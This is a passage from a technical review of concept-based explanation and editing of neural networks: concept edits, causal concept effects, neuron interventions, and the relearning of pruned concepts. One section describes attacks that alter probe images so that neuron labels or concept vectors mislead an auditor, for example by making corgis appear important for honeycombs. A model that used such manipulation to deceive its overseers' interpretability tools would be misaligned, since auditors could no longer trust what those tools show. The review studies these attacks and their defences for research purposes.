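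Such edits improved predictions in artificial data and in a dataset of animals, but ordinary networks did not respond to them in the chest X-ray tests of *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. The task was to decide whether an X-ray shows any finding, and the concepts were specific findings from radiologists' reports. The failure is surprising because correct values for these concepts should almost determine the answer. The activations may contain information about the findings that the prediction hardly depends on. Alternatively, the probe, which identified the findings with only modest accuracy, may have been too inaccurate to move the activations in the right direction.

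The edits began to work after Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers to respond to them. The fine-tuning also raised the AUC without any edits, from 0.789 to 0.808. Edits to post-hoc bottlenecks helped only slightly, made no difference, or made performance worse.

Shi and colleagues tested edits to single predictions on a much larger scale in 2026. Their network turns both an image and the name of a class into scores for the same list of concepts, and predicts the class whose scores match the image best. For each test image, they raised the scores of the concepts that the image's labels listed as present:

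| Dataset | Before | After | Errors corrected | Correct predictions changed | After, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | 81.08% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% | 53.54% |

On the bird dataset, the edit introduced about one error for every two it fixed. Shuffling the labels kept the number of concepts per image the same, so the gain depends on which concepts the edit raises.

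The labels may have revealed the correct class, though. Shi and colleagues produced their training labels with an object detector that searched each image only for the concepts listed for its true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, every raised concept came from the correct class's list, and raising it would favour that class even if the detector had marked the concept wrongly. Shuffling the labels removes this hint along with their meaning, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Searching every image for the concepts of all classes would remove the hint.

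In one example, the network wrongly classified an image as "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image showed no such sign. Setting the concept's score to zero for that class corrected the error. Because this edit changes the class's scores rather than the image's, it would also affect photographs of real barbershops with signs if left in place.

### Choosing between the edits

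| Edit | What it changes | Annotation needed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Effect on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | Logits of 233 classes, for all images | 13 hours, reusable for other ImageNet networks | Falls by 0.6 points in the labelled network, hardly at all in most others | Their logits stay the same |
| Rule rewriting | Weights of one layer | One altered image, plus images for choosing the settings | Three of 246 other snow images lost | Reaches every class with the concept |
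| Single weight | One weight per class | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of images labelled with the feature | Average falls by about 5 points on two tasks and rises on one | Small unless classes share the feature |
| P-ClArC | One layer's activations, for all images | Images with and without the artefact | Depends on the concept vector | Removes the direction for every class |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | A concept's weight in a new classifier | Concepts, and a person's choice of which to remove | 0.2 to 4.2 points lower before any edit | Small if the edit applies to one class |
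| Editing one prediction | Activations or concept scores for one image | Concept values for each image to correct | Other images unaffected | None beyond that image |

SpuFix is the best-supported method for a shortcut that affects one class, because it does not change the other logits and it passed a small test on independently collected photographs. Rule rewriting suits a change that should apply to many classes, such as how the classifier handles snow on roads. Its effect on other classes is an advantage there, but the same edit would be harmful in a dataset where snow is essential for recognising some classes.

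Correcting single predictions makes sense only if a person can judge the concepts more easily than the class. Someone who can see that an animal is fierce and muscular can usually see that it is a bear. The method is more promising in medicine, where a doctor may be sure of individual findings but not of the diagnosis. The X-ray task is a poor test of that use because any single finding already determines the class.

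## Testing whether a concept explanation is causal

The edits described so far can change a prediction, but they do not show that the concept named in a label affects that prediction. Showing this requires changing the concept itself and tracing its effect on the class score.

### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier as follows:

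causal concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output for a class, and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image, and do(C = 0) means removing it, with everything else left unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, so the result would also include the effect of anything that tends to accompany the concept. If cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, cars can look like a reason for predicting "bicycle" even when editing them out doesn't change the output.

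The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts such as day and night, because adding one to a photograph removes the other.

Goyal and colleagues tested the definition on two sets of images where they could measure the true effect. In the first, each image showed a single red or green bar, and the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the second, the researchers pasted the same object into some of the photographs, and the network had to tell bathrooms from showers. They compared the true effect with the plain comparison and with TCAV, the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors in 2018.

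| Concept | Share of images with it, by class | True effect | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In another set, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still ignored colour, but TCAV gave colour the highest possible score. A network can therefore ignore a feature that correlates strongly with the class in its training data. The pasted object mattered only because bathrooms and showers are easy to confuse. The network tended to ignore the object when the classes were easier to tell apart.

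TCAV's usual score is the share of a class's images in which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. It ignores the size of the increase, so it can be 1.0 even if the effect is tiny in every image. This can mislead people who read it as a measure of importance.

Most concepts are harder to change than a pasted object. For these, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. With pairs generated from scratch, the estimates for the pasted object were within about 0.06 of the true effect. When they started from a real photograph and generated its counterpart, the estimate for the last row of the table was 0.35, half the true value. Explaining a particular photograph is therefore harder than estimating an average. The generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break, for example by drawing cars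 whenever it draws bicycles.

### The part that runs through a neuron

Let x₁ be a photograph with a bed and x₀ the same photograph without it. The bed's total effect on the class score f divides into two parts:

total effect = f(x₁) − f(x₀)

effect through the neuron = f(x₁) − f(x₁, with the neuron held at its value for x₀)

effect by other routes = f(x₁, with the neuron held at its value for x₀) − f(x₀)

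In the last hidden layer, the effect through the neuron is its outgoing weight times the change in its activation, as in the first example. In earlier layers neurons interact, so the effects through single neurons need not add up to the total. Rountree and colleagues therefore use a formula with a separate term for interactions:

total effect = direct effect + sum of the effects through each concept + interaction

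The direct effect is the part that passes through none of the concepts.

### Beds and carpets

A label can pass a matching test and a removal test and still be causally wrong. Suppose that a bed and a carpet are either both present or both absent in 90% of 1,000 photographs. A neuron responds only to carpets and adds 1.0 to the "bedroom" logit whenever it is active.

| Contents | Photographs | Neuron active | Added to "bedroom" logit |
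|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and carpet | 450 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Bed only | 50 | No | 0 |
| Carpet only | 50 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Neither | 450 | No | 0 |

Of the 500 photographs that activate the neuron, 450 show a bed. The IoU over whole images is 450/550, or 82%, far higher than most real neurons reach with any concept. If the concept set lacks "carpet", the neuron gets the label "bed". Network Dissection would probably avoid this mistake, because beds and carpets cover different pixels, but methods that compare whole images would not.

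Switching the neuron off lowers the logit by 1.0 in 90% of the photographs with a bed, which seems to confirm the label. The plain comparison also supports the label, because the neuron adds an average of 0.9 to the logit in photographs with a bed and 0.1 in the others, a difference of 0.8.

But adding or removing a bed changes nothing, so the bed's causal effect is zero. The carpet's causal effect is 1.0, and all of it is transmitted by the "bed" neuron. Weakening this neuron to make the classifier depend less on beds would instead make it depend less on carpets.

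Someone with carpet annotations could discover the error by looking at the 100 photographs that contain only one of the two, but this works only for concepts that somebody thought to annotate. Goyal and colleagues argue that nobody can hope to account for every concept in natural images, so they change the image instead.

### Copy-paste examples

Mu and Andreas used their neuron labels to predict how changing an image would affect the classifier. They took the neurons with the largest weights to a class, looked for labels that seemed odd for that class, and edited an image by hand to match one of those labels. For example, a neuron that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

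In another case, a neuron for water that is not blue contributed to "swimming hole", and making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". This edit also worked in several of the three other networks Mu and Andreas tried. The igloo edit did not work in all of them, so they attribute its effect to a quirk of the network they had studied. The size and position of the edits also mattered. The igloo edit was quite reliable as long as the igloo was not too small, while an edit meant to change "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable.

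The paper gives four examples for language inference. In one, a neuron that responded to the word "nobody" favoured "contradiction". The first sentence of the original pair, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", implies the second, which says that the ladies are cooking. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network predicted "contradiction".

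These examples show that a label can lead a person to a real weakness. Mu and Andreas chose them for their odd labels and report no success rate, so readers can't tell how often this works. A more informative test would choose cases by a rule set in advance, such as the top neuron for each of 100 classes, and compare the edits with edits that paste in same-sized objects matching no label.

The examples also don't show whether the labelled neuron caused the change in prediction. The igloo may have acted through other neurons. Repeating the edit while holding the labelled neuron at its original value would settle this. If the prediction still became "clean room", the effect would have come through other neurons, and the label would have matched it only by luck. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

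### Benchmarks with known counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the version of an input that would have existed if one thing had been different. Counterfactuals are easier to produce for text than for photographs, because people can rewrite a sentence. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people checked each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect now had the intended rating.

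The benchmark measures the effect of each edit on a review and compares it with the effect that an explanation method predicts. If changing a review to say the food was bad lowers the probability of five stars from 0.7 to 0.2, the effect is −0.5, and a method that predicts −0.3 is off by 0.2.

Abraham and colleagues tested six concept methods, including TCAV, on a BERT language model they had trained to predict star ratings. Almost all did worse than a simple baseline that uses no information from inside the network. The baseline predicts the effect of bad food by finding a different review with bad food and otherwise similar ratings, then taking the difference between the network's outputs for the two reviews. Only two methods matched it on any measure. One of them, which removes every direction from which a linear classifier can detect the concept, tied with the baseline on the direction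 of effects but not on their size.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV and two other methods, because the baseline received the direction of the change and estimates of the review's other ratings, and they did not. TCAV was also designed to measure sensitivity, not to predict how far a probability will move. Still, the result counts against using such scores to predict what a change will do.

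The rewritten reviews can also help us understand the network. The table shows the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | Network's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns align well for food and noise, but the network reacts to service about 45% more strongly than people do. Abraham and colleagues still describe the columns as well aligned.

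Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a person's rewrite only approximates the true counterfactual, since nobody knows what the reviewer would have written. They instead generate texts, such as CVs, using a causal model that specifies how concepts influence each other and a language model that turns the concepts into text. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same random choices.

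This gives exact answers, but only for an artificial world whose rules the researchers wrote. Toker and colleagues tested methods on five language models and three tasks: detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. The best methods again compared similar texts, this time using activations from a network trained on the same task, but they still left much room for improvement. The benchmark also scores whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. This score is fairer to methods like TCAV that don't give effect sizes.

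Counterfactuals can also be used to check language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk* (2025) measures how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer, and compares this with how often the model's explanations mention the concept.

All of these benchmarks measure the total effect of a concept. They can show that an explanation is wrong about what matters, but not whether the effect runs through a particular neuron.

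### Making a network "perceive" a concept

A researcher can also leave the input alone and set the neurons to the values they would have if the concept were there. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023), in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, proposed a method for this, and they tested it on more data in 2025 in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*. It works as follows:

1. Collect inputs with the concept and inputs without it, typically 200 of each.
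2. For each neuron, measure how little its activations in the two groups overlap.
3. Select the neurons with the least overlap, adding more until the method stops improving on a validation set.
4. To inject the concept, set each selected neuron to its median activation on inputs with the concept. To remove it, use the median on inputs without it.

Most of the tests use artificial pictures of trains, whose classes follow strict rules. A train is "type A" if it is empty or a war train, and any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. Injecting "reinforced car" into a picture of a train with only a passenger car should therefore change the network's answer to "type A", and it did in 99.8% of cases. Across four concepts, the output changed in 91% to 100% of the cases where it should have, and stayed the same in at least 98% of the cases where it should have. Each concept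 needed only 11 to 21 of the network's roughly two million neurons.

This result is impressive, but it is partly due to the third step, which selects neurons by whether changing them produces the output that the rules require on the validation set. The method therefore chooses neurons for their effect on the output as well as for their response to the concept. The effect is real, because the tests used new pictures, but the tests do not show that neurons chosen only for matching a concept would work as well. The study also has no control that changes the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

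One result shows how hard such interventions are to interpret. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected "empty train" into pictures of trains with passenger cars, then used a small separate network to check, from the activations, whether the original network still detected a passenger car. In 95.6% of cases it no longer did. But when they injected "passenger car" into pictures of empty trains, the original network stopped detecting an empty train in only 2% of cases.

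They conclude that the network had learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. The two rules are logically equivalent, so the asymmetry must come from how the network computes the concepts or from how the small network reads them. For example, changing a neuron can only affect the layers after it. If the network computes whether the train is empty before or separately from whether it has a passenger car, injecting the passenger-car concept may not affect the empty-train concept.

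The method also worked on traffic signs, producing the expected output in 91% to 100% of cases. The test closest to ordinary image classification used a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet and the concept "face of a Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. Covering the dogs' faces lowered accuracy on that breed from 70% to 36%, which is evidence that the face matters. Injecting the concept into 109 neurons raised accuracy to 64% with the faces still covered.

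The recovery is weaker evidence than the drop. The 98 example images all showed ridgebacks, so the neurons may represent the breed as a whole more than its face. Setting them to typical ridgeback values could then make the classifier label almost any photograph a ridgeback. Injecting the concept into photographs of other breeds would show how often this happens. Injecting another breed's face into the covered photographs would show whether the type of face matters.

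### Two classes at a time

Because a prediction depends only on the differences between logits, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure a concept's effect on one such difference:

margin = logit of class a − logit of class b

Suppose a concept adds 3.0 to the logit of "beagle" and 2.8 to that of "English foxhound". It adds only 0.2 to the margin of "beagle" over "English foxhound", even though it looks very important from the "beagle" logit alone. If it added 3.3 to "English foxhound", it would lower that margin by 0.3.

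Visser and colleagues use an algorithm to extract ten concepts per class from the activations of a ResNet-50, so the concepts are directions without human labels. They rank the concepts by their estimated effect on the margin, then check the ranking by removing the top concepts' directions from the activations. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, removing the top two concepts moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. Their ranking's advantage over ordinary importance rankings was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class, such as one that came from images of beagles but supported "English foxhound".

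This check is fairly easy to pass because the concepts come from the layer just before the logits. If the logits are weighted sums of these activations, as in most networks of this type, estimating a concept's effect and measuring the effect of removing it are nearly the same calculation. The two results can differ mainly because the concept directions overlap.

Visser and colleagues also measured side effects by comparing the change in the margin between two classes with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. For similar classes such as the beagle and the foxhound, removing the top concepts also changed a good deal of the general evidence for "dog". The interventions were more specific when the two classes were less alike, so edits are least precise for the pairs a classifier is most likely to confuse.

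### Probes and answers in a language model

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared what probes can read from a language model's activations with the model's answers. The task was to sort 60 statements from a personality questionnaire into five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They trained probes to read the trait from each layer's activations, and looked for neurons that respond more to statements about one trait than to statements about the others.

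Harada and Hamada intervened on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They set the 30% of neurons most selective for the target trait to very high values, and the 30% most selective for the correct trait to very low values. For some traits, the prediction of a probe at layer 16 then switched to the target trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's own answers switched to the target in only about 50% of cases for the best trait, and many switched to a third trait instead, often extraversion.

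Those answers came from interventions throughout the model. When Harada and Hamada changed neurons only in layer 16, the success rate for the answers was close to zero, even though changes in that layer had moved the probe strongly. This is the study's clearest result because it distinguishes what a probe can read from what the model uses. A probe at layer 16 reads the activations where the intervention changed them, but the change must pass through all the later layers to affect the answer.

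Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the change, but they did not test this. The later layers might also recompute the trait from the statement's text, or they might never have relied on these neurons. The study has only 60 statements and no random-neuron control. Changing 30% of the neurons is also crude, so even the successes are weak evidence about any single neuron.

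### Training the explanation to be causal

Rountree and colleagues try to build causal explanations into the network. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) keeps the hidden layers of a trained network and replaces its final step. A new encoder turns the last hidden activations into a separate vector for each named concept, and a new output stage receives only these vectors, so the direct effect in their formula is zero by design.

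Besides learning the task and the concept labels, the wrapper can train with three causal losses:

- **Necessity** penalises any change in the output when the vector of an absent concept takes on values typical of its presence.
- **Sufficiency** requires the separate contributions of the present concepts to add up to the correct output.
- **Independence** requires the contributions of all concepts to add up to the full output, without interactions.

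Suppose an aircraft controller gives an output of 0 with all concepts off, 0.2 with only "lead pursuit" on and 0.5 with only "climb" on. If both together give 1.0, the independence loss is (1.0 − (0.2 + 0.5))², or 0.09.

The first loss trains the network not to react when someone switches on an absent concept. "Necessity" is an odd name for this, because a concept is usually called necessary if removing it changes the output. If "dive" controls the aircraft, switching it on during a climb should change the output. The loss may keep absent concepts from interfering, but it discourages the kind of effect that Goyal and colleagues define.

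To evaluate the wrapper, Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the output runs through concepts that are present in the input:

| Task | Earlier concept model | CCW-Net without causal losses | CCW-Net with causal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Racing game | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Bird species | 41.6% | 91.3% | |

The earlier models did no better on the first two tasks than if the effect had been spread evenly over all concepts, even though they identified the concepts with at least 90% accuracy. A model can therefore identify concepts accurately without its output depending on them. Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its structure, and in the racing game the causal losses made no clear difference. The bird result follows partly from the design, because the test sets each concept to "absent" and records the change. CCW-Net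 already represents absent concepts by vectors close to zero, so setting them to "absent" changes them little.

CCW-Net replaces the original network's final step, so its explanations describe a new model that can behave differently from the original. In the racing game, CCW-Net's error in reproducing the target actions was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, although both could complete the track. The explanations describe the system in use if an operator replaces the original network with CCW-Net, but they are only a hypothesis about the original if it stays in use.

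Even for the new model, the explanation begins at the concept vectors, and Rountree and colleagues state that they make no claim about effects from the input to the output. If nearly every training photograph with a bed also had a carpet, the "bed" vector could respond to carpets and still satisfy all three losses. Label errors also matter more than concept accuracy suggests. In the aircraft task, making 10% of the training labels wrong reduced the share of the effect that ran through present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

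### How a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention may put the network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose that one neuron responds to bright snow and another to dark rooms, and each sometimes reaches an activation of 3. Setting both to 3 at once is unrealistic, even though each value is realistic on its own, and the later layers' response may not show how the network normally behaves. Abraham and colleagues note that methods that change internal representations are prone to this problem. It is a particular concern in Harada and Hamada's study because they pushed a large share of the neurons to extreme values at once.

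Defenders can reply that the values don't have to be extreme. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use medians from real inputs, which makes each value typical but still allows unusual combinations. In their evaluation, Rountree and colleagues go further by taking concept vectors from real inputs that resemble the one under test and using only combinations of concepts that occur in the data. Editing the image avoids the problem in one sense, because the network computes every activation itself. But an igloo in a corridor is also an unusual input, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

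An intervention may also change more than the intended concept. Removing a "beagle" direction also removes evidence for dogs in general, and boosting agreeableness can produce answers about extraversion. Image edits can have the same problem, since pasting in a bed covers part of the floor. The intervention then does change the output, but the concept it is named after is the wrong explanation for the change.

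It helps to measure the side effects, as Visser and colleagues do with their broader contrasts. Some side effects can also be defended as part of the concept's effect on the output. If detecting an empty train causes the network to stop detecting passenger cars, holding passenger-car detection fixed would underestimate the effect of "empty train". Toker and colleagues deliberately let a change in one concept affect the others that depend on it, while Goyal and colleagues hold the others fixed. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different effects, so researchers have to say which one they mean.

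Compensation by other neurons causes the opposite error by making an effect look too small. Suppose neuron A adds 1.0 to a logit and suppresses neuron B, which would otherwise add 0.8. Switching A off removes 1.0 but lets B add 0.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2. A researcher might conclude that the network barely uses A. Redundant neurons, which made single removals misleading earlier, can hide an effect in the same way.

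Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to change the prediction needs the net effect of 0.2, because compensation will also happen when the edited network is in use. Someone who wants to know how the original prediction came about needs the effect with B held at its original value, which is 1.0. Reporting both figures would also show whether compensation had occurred, which is the check missing from Harada and Hamada's explanation.

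## How concept-based control can fail

Researchers label a neuron by running probe images through the network to see what the neuron responds to. If someone alters these images, the label can change even though the classifier stays the same.

### Labels that change when the classifier doesn't

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, measured how easily this happens. They labelled the neurons of a VGG-16 scene classifier with Network Dissection and with MILAN, a method that describes neurons in free text. They then added random noise to every probe image and labelled the neurons again. Even the strongest noise was too faint to see. The table shows the share of neurons in the last convolutional layer whose label changed:

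| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The 28% highlighted in the paper's abstract, for a noise level of 0.02, applies only to MILAN. It is the less certain of the two figures, because the wording of a free-text description can change while its meaning stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues counted a description as changed if its similarity to the old one fell below a cut-off. They read 500 pairs of descriptions and chose the cut-off that made false alarms as common as misses.

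Deliberate changes to the images alter far more neuron labels than random noise does. The attack slightly adjusts the pixels of each chosen image to lower the neuron's activation where its current concept appears and raise it where another concept appears. Altering fewer than 10% of the images, with no pixel value changed by more than 4/255 of its range, changed Network Dissection's label for 96% of the neurons tested in the same layer. The most damaging type of random noise, applied to all the images at a level of 0.02, changed the label for only 12.5%.

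Giving a neuron a particular new label is harder. It worked for 49% of the neurons at 4/255 and 57% at 6/255, and for fewer in a ResNet-50. In one successful case, altering 4% of the images changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed", with an IoU of 0.17. This is nearly three times the average that Mu and Andreas found for the best single concepts, so requiring a minimum IoU would not have exposed the false label. Checking the network's accuracy on the probe images would not have helped much either, since accuracy fell by less than 2% in the same attack on MILAN.

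Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to skin colour but has to use images supplied by the developer. An auditor who collects the images independently is safe from this attack. The effect of random noise is a more general problem, since it shows that some labels score so little above the next-best concept that trivial differences between images determine which one is chosen.

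### How stable a label is

One remedy is to report how often a neuron keeps the same label when the probe images change. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new sets of probe images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and label the neuron using each set. They list the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the labels were "dog" 60 times, "fur" 30 times, "cat" 7 times and "grass" 3 times, the report would be "dog, fur or cat". In a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses the concept's position in the image.

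They also calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU over whole images, with probability 1 − δ, the error for every concept in the set is at most

√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

C is the number of concepts, and n is the number of images that activate the neuron, contain the concept, or both. With 1,000 concepts, a δ of 5% and an n of 1,000, the bound is 0.073. For many neurons, the IoU with the best-matching concept is below that. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 53,000 such images. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller, but it shows why a large concept set needs many images.

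Yan and colleagues also prove a minimum probability that the list includes the right concept. The proof assumes that this concept is in the concept set and beats all others by a fixed margin. It also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images. Because the runs share these images, the method offers little protection against tampering. If 4% of the original images are altered, about 4% of each new set will be too, and "bed" may win every time.

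*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals more directly with changes to the concept dataset. Its method searches for a circuit, a set of connected network components that together perform some function. It repeats the search with random deletions from the dataset and leaves a component undecided if the results are too inconsistent. The resulting circuit is guaranteed to stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee covers only that kind of change, and a stable circuit may still capture only part of the computation.

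### Corgis and honeycombs

Concept vectors are easier to attack than neuron labels because a few dozen example images can determine the whole vector. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered such images so that their activations moved towards those of a different concept, while the images still looked like the original concept to a human viewer.

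Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its average activations are (0, 0) for random images, (1, 0) for corgis and (0, 1) for honeycomb patterns. The concept vector for "corgi" is then (1, 0). If the "honeycomb" class depends only on the second neuron, its gradient is (0, 1), and the dot product with the corgi vector is 0. The attack moves the average activations of the corgi examples to (0, 1). The corgi vector becomes (0, 1), the dot product rises to 1, and corgis seem important for recognising honeycombs.

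In an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, this attack raised the importance scores of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures for "honeycomb". Attacks that lowered scores hid real associations, such as the one between scaly textures and snakes. The attacker doesn't need access to the target network. Striped images altered to attack InceptionV1 also made stripes seem unimportant for "zebra" in a MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer.

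A concept vector also depends on the images without the concept, and Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of these images is fairly arbitrary. The simplest kind of concept vector is the average activation for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. Suppose the images with the concept average (2, 1). If the images without it average (1, 1), the vector is (1, 0). If they average (2, 0) instead, the vector is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first even though the concept images are the same.

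More examples of the same kind would reduce the random variation in the vector, but not the difference between one kind of comparison image and another. Brown and Kvinge repeated their measurements with 70 sets of comparison images, but drew them all at random from ImageNet. Schnoor and colleagues also constructed vectors that raised or lowered the scores of chosen classes in a ResNet-18. They constructed these in the activation space, as a worst case, so it is still unclear how closely a real choice of images could reproduce the effect.

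Current defences still protect concept vectors only partly. *GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from several layers into one, so that an attack on a single layer has less effect. In a test on the concept "dotted", Brown and Kvinge's attack still raised the average score across layers by 43%, compared with 62% for ordinary concept vectors. The test covered only one concept in one network.

Concept bottlenecks have a similar weakness. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) finds standard ones highly vulnerable to small, targeted changes in their concept scores, and reports that an added training penalty makes them substantially more robust. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks*, instead check each explanation against logical rules, such as "a dog has fur" and "a dog has no wings". Every combination of concepts gets a probability:

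probability = e^(total weight of the rules it satisfies) / sum of the same quantity over all combinations

With just these two rules, each with a weight of 1, "fur, no wings" has a probability of 53% for a dog and "wings, no fur" has 7%. If an explanation's probability is too far below the highest possible one, the method changes the concepts to satisfy more rules and recomputes the prediction. The method needs no knowledge of the attack, but it assumes that the attack left the predicted class unchanged. It could also hide a real fault. If the network mistook a dog's ears for wings, "wings" would be an accurate explanation, but the method would remove it.

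### Knowing where a concept is and knowing where to edit

Even an accurate label or vector may not show where to make an edit. The best-known evidence concerns facts in language models, not concepts in classifiers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studies causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The method disrupts the model's processing of the words "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activations brings back the right answer, the fact seems to be stored in that layer.

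Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layer's weights to edit, and found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well edits to that layer changed the fact. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of the tracing results. The relationship was somewhat stronger when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success much better than tracing did.

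One response is that tracing, which restores activations, shows which layers an answer passes through but not which layers retrieve it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) identified the components that retrieve facts and edited those. These edits lasted better under rephrased questions and further training than edits guided by tracing the output. Localisation may therefore help if it identifies the mechanism that retrieves the fact.

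In a classifier's earlier layers, a concept may be easy to detect in one place but easier to change in another, and the only way to find out is to try the same edit in several layers. This problem is smaller in the last hidden layer, where each neuron's effect on a class is easy to calculate.

### Removed concepts can return

Further training may restore a concept that was successfully removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this with three small language models trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all of a model's neurons by how differently each responds to place names and to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and then retrained the model on the same task. The table gives F1-scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers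 that are right.

| Stage | DistilBERT, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, concept neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning, then regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, layer 6, the last layer, had 22% of the neurons most closely tied to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, 20%. In DistilGPT2, the concept shifted from the last layer to the one before it, while in the larger GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across the layers.

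Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT initially responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded most to words such as "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to both groups. Retraining can therefore make neurons polysemantic, so labels assigned before retraining may no longer fit.

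The DistilGPT2 results are weaker evidence. Pruning random neurons did much more damage than pruning the concept neurons, the opposite of what should happen if the concept neurons were essential. This contradicts Lo and colleagues' interpretation of the drop from 0.434 to 0.385 as confirmation that they had removed important features. The model may have had little to relearn. The shares per layer come from a ranking of neurons, so they show where the concept is concentrated but not how much of it has returned.

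The concept's return is also unsurprising, since the retraining data rewarded the model for recognising place names. If an engineer removes a timestamp shortcut from an image classifier and then fine-tunes it on photographs in which timestamps still predict the class, they should expect the shortcut to return. If the new photographs had timestamps in every class, fine-tuning would not reward the model for using them. Lo and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks recovered from the loss of random filters, so image classifiers can probably reassign their neurons too.

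### A feature can be spurious and useful

Permanently removing a spurious feature does not always improve a classifier. Singla and colleagues examined 324 ImageNet classes for which people had identified both core and spurious neurons. For each class, they compared images correctly assigned to it with images wrongly assigned to it.

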